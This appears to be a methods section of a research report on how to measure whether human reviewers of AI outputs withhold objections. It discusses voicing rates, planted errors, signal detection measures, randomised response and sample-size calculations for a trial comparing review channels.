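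The paper hypothesizes that people will stay silent more when they worry about how others will judge them, when their team already has a climate of silence, and when their thinking is in line with the AI's output. It also predicts that these effects will be stronger where generative AI has become a familiar part of people's work. The possible consequences it lists include less willingness to share knowledge and more apathy about the task. The abstract reports no results for these hypotheses, so they are not yet evidence that AI silences teams.

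Their definition also includes people who agree with the AI and have nothing to add. Researchers on workplace silence usually exclude these people. A survey that counted them could find widespread "silence" in a team where nobody had withheld an objection. Asking people specifically about objections would still rely on memory, which proved unreliable in Asch's experiment.

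## How to measure withheld objections

To measure withheld objections, researchers need to know both what reviewers privately thought and what they said. Most of the logs and experiments described so far recorded only one of these.

### Overriding a partner's answer

Guo and Recalde (2023), in *Overriding in Teams*, recorded both in a laboratory experiment with 254 students in Melbourne, which *Management Science* published. It had three stages:

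1. Each student worked alone on 12 general-knowledge questions with three possible answers each, and stated how likely each answer was to be correct. The payment rule made honesty the best strategy.
2. The students then worked in fixed pairs on six of these questions. In each round, one student, chosen at random, answered first. The other saw that answer and could replace it. Both earned $3 if the final answer was right, and both learned who had submitted it.
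3. For the other six questions, the second student could not replace her partner's answer. She saw it and then privately stated again how likely each option was.

In one condition the students were anonymous. In the other, they saw a photo of their partner before the second stage and knew that their partner had seen theirs.

The second student's private favourite differed from her partner's answer about half the time in both conditions. Anonymous students replaced the answer in 43.8% of these disagreements. With photos, the rate was about 30%, a difference of 13.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 4 to 24 points).

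Some of the students who left their partner's answer unchanged had probably changed their minds on seeing it, so these percentages include both students who were persuaded and students who withheld an objection. The third stage helps to separate the two groups because it shows how often students still favoured a different answer after seeing their partner's. The table gives approximate rates calculated from the regression estimates, only for cases where the second student initially favoured a different answer.

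| | Anonymous | Photos |
|---|---|---|
| Still favoured a different answer after seeing the partner's | 51% | 56% |
| Replaced the partner's answer | 44% | 30% |
| Second row divided by first | 86% | 54% |

The anonymous students' behaviour roughly matched their private views, since the seven-point gap between the first two rows could be due to chance. The 26-point gap with photos is too large to be due to chance. Guo and Recalde attribute the extra silence to concern for social image. However, when they adjusted for factors such as the size of the disagreement, their estimate of how much the photos widened the gap fell from 19 points to 13 and became only marginally significant.

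The first two rows come from different questions, so we can't tell from the table which students kept quiet. The private measure is also noisy. When students answered first in a pair, their choice matched their earlier stated beliefs only 85% of the time, so even a completely candid group would not score 100%.

More overriding might not have produced better answers. Pairs were right about 11 percentage points more often when the second student replaced the answer, but Guo and Recalde estimate that accuracy would not have changed significantly if students had made the further overrides their private beliefs implied. The questions were hard, and the answers students first favoured were right only 38% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

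The second student is in a similar position to someone overseeing an AI system. She sees a proposed answer, can accept it by doing nothing, and has full authority to replace it. A replacement always became the final answer, so every voiced objection was counted. A study of AI review could keep this structure, have an AI system give the first answer, and vary who sees the reviewer's response. The photo effect would probably differ in size, because an AI system has no face and the students had no jobs at stake.

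### The voicing rate

The voicing rate is the share of private objections that reviewers voice. Written as a probability for channel c, it is

voicing rate in c = P(voiced | private objection, c)

When researchers estimate withheld objections, they should leave out objections that reviewers voiced but did not privately hold. Guo and Recalde's students replaced the answer in 13 (3.7%) of the cases where they had appeared to agree with it.

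Researchers can attribute a fall in this rate between two channels to suppression only if they assign reviewers to the channels at random. If reviewers chose for themselves, timid people might prefer the private form and make it look worse than it is.

Measuring the voicing rate doesn't require a known right answer. If a reviewer privately thinks an answer is too flattering and approves it anyway, she has withheld an objection, whether or not anyone else would agree with her.

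However, asking for a private verdict may prompt people to speak. A reviewer who has just written down what is wrong with an output has her objection ready and may want to be consistent with what she wrote. Guo and Recalde asked students for their updated beliefs in the third and last stage because they worried that asking earlier would affect the students' decisions to override.

One remedy is to collect private and voiced objections from different people. Suppose the organiser randomly divides the reviewers who use a channel into two halves, each doing 300 reviews. The first half only answers the private question and objects to 100 outputs (33%). The second half only uses the channel and objects to 40 (13%). The voicing rate is then about 40%, and answering the private question can't have prompted anyone to speak. However, this calculation assumes that there is a private objection behind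 every voiced one. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly compares people who saw AI advice with a control group who didn't, to estimate how often people accept the advice when a dataset lacks their first answers.

The channel may also change who has a private objection. Suppose 100 reviewers doubt an output, 50 strongly and 50 weakly. On a private form, 80% of the strong doubters and 20% of the weak ones object, so the voicing rate is 50%. In a group chat, the weak doubters see their colleagues' approvals and lose their doubts before anyone asks for their private views. If 80% of the remaining 50 doubters object, the voicing rate rises to 80%, although the number of objections falls from 50 to 40.

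Researchers can make the initial objectors in each channel similar on average by collecting private verdicts before reviewers know which channel they will use, then assigning channels at random. But asking for a private verdict first may affect whether reviewers later object. To check for this, a trial can skip the private question for a random quarter of reviewers. If they object in the channel about as often as the others, the question probably made little difference.

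Reviewers should also give a second private answer after using the channel. In the invented figures below, each column starts with 100 objections, and both versions of the chat have the same voicing rate.

| | Private form | Chat that silences | Chat that persuades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voiced the objection | 55 | 40 | 40 |
| Said nothing, still objected privately afterwards | 30 | 45 | 30 |
| Said nothing, no longer objected | 15 | 15 | 30 |

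Only the first chat increases the number of withheld objections. In the second, the reviewers' private views changed.

Asch's line-judging research supports asking reviewers privately. Macmillan's textbook chapter *14.2 Effects of Others’ Examples and Opinions* describes a 1956 version in which subjects heard the others answer aloud but wrote down their own answers. Conformity fell to about a third of its level when subjects answered aloud, which fits Deutsch and Gerard's account of normative influence. Some conformity remained even in private, which is a reason to collect each reviewer's first private verdict before they see anyone else's answer.

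### Planted errors and signal detection

Private answers show whether a reviewer had an objection, but not whether it was justified. Researchers can test that by planting known errors among correct outputs. They need the correct outputs because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) used this method with 12 experts who rated teaching videos. The experts first scored each video alone. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each one. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors.

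The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They caught 55% of the errors four points off but only 29% of those two points off, so the results of such a test depend heavily on which errors the researchers choose. Suitable errors are also hard to choose, and Dong and colleagues had to discard 8 of their 34 planted errors, partly because the experts had no clear consensus on the right score.

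The experts revised their own scores after only 21% of their encounters with a planted error. That doesn't mean they withheld objections in the other 79%, because an expert who thinks the AI's score is wrong has good reason to keep her own, and she could object through the agreement rating.

Signal detection theory is one way to analyse such results. It applies to decisions based on uncertain evidence, such as whether a medical test indicates a disease. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to study oversight because it separates how well people detect errors from how readily they report them.

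Let H be the hit rate, the share of flawed outputs that a reviewer objects to, and let F be the false-alarm rate, the share of sound outputs that she objects to. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The two measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones, and a higher criterion means she objects less readily.

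| | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 60% | 40% |
| False alarms | 20% | 9% |
| d′ | 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.1 | −0.25 + 1.34 = 1.1 |
| Criterion | −½ × (0.25 − 0.84) = 0.29 | −½ × (−0.25 − 1.34) = 0.80 |

Reviewers tell flawed outputs from sound ones equally well in both channels, but they object less readily in channel B. Accuracy would be a misleading summary of this difference. If half of all outputs are flawed, reviewers are right 70% of the time in channel A and about 66% in channel B. If only one output in ten is flawed, they are right 78% of the time in channel A and 86% in channel B. Channel B then looks better, even though reviewers miss 60% of the flawed outputs there, compared with 40% in channel A.

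The experts in *EduPanel* had a d′ of about 1.13 and a criterion of about 0.72, which puts them close to channel B.

The formulas fail when a reviewer catches every planted error or none, because z is then infinite. This is common when each reviewer sees only a few errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard correction, which adds half a hit and one trial, so five hits out of five become 5.5 ÷ 6, or 92%. The false-alarm rate gets the same correction.

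Researchers should also record the reason for each objection. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five AI models to check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke exactly one of the customer's requirements. The models rejected nearly all the flawed recommendations and correctly named the broken requirement in 98% of those rejections. But one model's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts of how the recommender had done its checks became more detailed, a change that could not be seen from hit rates alone. People may respond differently to such accounts, but the same scoring would show whether a human reviewer had found the flaw or was suspicious of everything.

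An interface can shift people's criterion without changing d′. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a theme, with one of four kinds of AI help or none. The three designs that included a recommendation made people more willing to say the theme was present, while a design that only helped them explore the evidence had no clear effect. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly. A hit in this experiment meant finding a theme, not catching an AI error, so the results don't show that recommendations discourage objections.

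### Why a shifted criterion does not prove withholding

A higher criterion doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are keeping quiet, because the criterion can also change when people perceive things differently. Witt, Taylor and colleagues demonstrate this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. They simulated people judging whether lines were long or short. Arrow-like tails made the lines look 13% longer or shorter, as in a well-known optical illusion. The tails changed the measured criterion but not d′, even though the simulated people always used the same cut-off for calling a line "long".

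The same thing could happen in a review. Suppose each output gives a reviewer some amount of doubt, averaging 0 for sound outputs and 1.1 for flawed ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If she objects whenever her doubt exceeds 0.84, she produces channel A's results. Channel B could produce its results by raising her threshold to 1.34. It could also leave her threshold alone and make every output seem more convincing, which lowers her doubt by 0.5 each time. Her objections would be the same in both cases, but her private answers could differ:

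| | Channel A | Channel B: reviewers keep quiet | Channel B: outputs seem sounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs privately rejected | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Flawed outputs objected to in the channel | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Voicing rate for flawed outputs | 100% | 67% | 100% |

Anonymity might help in the second column but not in the third.

People have a threshold for saying "wrong" even in private, so a private question may not measure withheld objections accurately. If researchers ask "Do you have any doubts?" in private and "Do you want to reject this?" in the channel, many people will reasonably answer yes to the first and no to the second. Researchers could ask for the probability that the output is flawed and decide in advance what counts as an objection, such as anything above 50%. They should also use the same standard for rejecting an output in every channel.

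### Entropy, logs, delays and follow-up questions

Organisers who can't run an experiment may look for signs of withholding in data they already have, such as label entropy, which the video-labelling study used to measure the variety of annotators' answers. Withholding might lower entropy, but it can also raise it. Suppose eight of ten reviewers privately reject an output, but three of those eight approve it in the channel. The recorded split is then five to five, and entropy rises from 0.72 bits to 1 bit, the maximum for two labels. Because entropy is calculated from recorded answers, it can't show whether anyone misreported their view unless their private answers are also known.

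Edit logs can provide more direct clues. If an annotator selects "unsafe", reads a colleague's approval and changes her answer to "safe", she may have dropped an objection or corrected a mistaken click. Gutiérrez and colleagues logged how far annotators moved each suggested boundary and whether they split, merged or relabelled segments. These records can show how closely annotators followed the model, but an annotator who disagreed and changed nothing would leave the same trace as one who agreed.

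ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision and why. It also suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, which use deliberately misleading information to test whether human review is meaningful. Using both would show which planted errors reviewers let through, but not whether they had noticed them.

A reviewer might take a long time to object because she is afraid to speak, or equally because she is checking the output or typing. Delays also differ between interfaces. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people took an average of 28.9 seconds per decision with a plain recommendation and 48.5 seconds with the tool for exploring evidence. An objection that nobody voiced has no delay to measure, but within a single channel, an unusually slow approval could help an organiser decide which reviewers to ask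 about their doubts.

Anonymous follow-up questions come closest to measuring what reviewers withheld. They work best soon after the review and about a particular output, since people remember their own conformity poorly. Calculating a voicing rate for individuals weakens anonymity, however, because researchers have to match each private answer to what that person said in the channel. An outside organisation could hold the codes that link the two, but a contractor might still worry that her employer will get access.

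If reviewers don't trust that arrangement, the organiser can use randomised response, a technique from survey research. Each reviewer secretly tosses a coin before answering whether she approved an output she thought was wrong. On heads she says "yes" regardless, and on tails she answers truthfully. If 62% say "yes", about 24% withheld an objection, because 50% + ½ × 24% = 62%. Nobody else can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission or the result of the coin toss. To get an equally precise estimate in this example, the organiser would need about five times as many answers as with a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

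### A trial of three channels

A trial could compare a private form, a named group chat and a chat with the AI system under review. It might run as follows:

1. Researchers prepare AI outputs, some sound and some with planted errors that reviewers could find using the materials provided. Independent experts check both kinds.
2. Reviewers examine a batch of outputs alone. For each one, they give the probability that it is flawed and a short reason, and earn a bonus for accuracy. Their colleagues and employer can't see these answers. A random quarter of reviewers examine the outputs without answering.
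3. The researchers put reviewers into teams of four and randomly assign each team to a channel. Reviewers learn only now which channel they will use. Members of teams assigned to the form or the AI chat work separately.
4. Reviewers discuss or comment on each output in their channel. Everyone has the same materials and deadline, and knows that the same manager will read the record.
5. Reviewers answer the private question again.
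6. Coders who haven't seen the planted-error key compare the reasons given in private with what each reviewer said in the channel.

Among reviewers who objected in step 2, the main result is the share who voiced their objection. The second private answer shows how many of the unvoiced objections reviewers withheld and how many they abandoned.

In the group chat, if Bob points out the missing refund first, Ann may see no need to repeat it, and a simple count would treat her objection as withheld. To avoid this, the researchers could ask everyone in all three channels to finish with "accept" or "reject", which their channel's usual readers would see. Ann's "reject" would then count as voicing her objection.

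In the AI chat, an objection should count as voiced even if the AI system talks the reviewer out of it. Otherwise the researchers would count an objection she raised and then withdrew as one she never raised. They should also keep the model and its instructions fixed, because a system that readily admits mistakes could draw more objections than one that defends its work.

If the voicing rate is lower in the group chat than on the form, the cause could be the use of real names, the visibility of colleagues' answers or the order in which people speak. A fourth group using the same chat under pseudonyms would isolate the effect of real names.

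The researchers should report voicing rates separately for flawed and sound outputs, because a channel that discourages only mistaken objections does no harm.

The trial needs enough private objections to detect a difference in voicing rates. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number per channel is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two voicing rates. To distinguish 40% from 55%, a difference slightly larger than the fall in overriding that Guo and Recalde found with photos, this gives

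n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 170

This assumes independent objections, but one timid reviewer may withhold all of hers. Researchers allow for such clustering by multiplying n by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of private objections from each cluster and ρ is how strongly they are correlated. If each reviewer supplies four objections and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 1.3 and the requirement rises to 221 private objections per channel. If one review in three yields a private objection, that means 663 reviews, or about 55 reviewers who each examine 12 outputs. The quarter of reviewers who skip the first private question add nothing to this count, so the full total is 884 reviews per channel.

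The group chat could require more private objections, because its members influence one another, which makes the whole team the cluster. Four reviewers with four objections each would supply 16, and the factor would be 2.5 at the same correlation. That would require 425 private objections from 1,275 reviews, before allowing for the quarter of reviewers who skip the question. Recruiting more teams and giving each person only three outputs would bring the factor back to 1.3.

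These numbers are also enough for only one main comparison, such as the private form against the group chat. Testing all three pairs of channels, with a stricter significance threshold of 1.7% for each, would require about 885 reviews instead of 663. Detecting a smaller difference would take even more reviews. Distinguishing 40% from 50% takes about 385 private objections per channel, even without clustering.

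Guo and Recalde planned for at least 288 students but ended up with only 124 pairs, who produced 390 disagreements. A small pilot would help a team avoid such a shortfall by showing how often reviewers privately object and how similar each reviewer's decisions are to one another.
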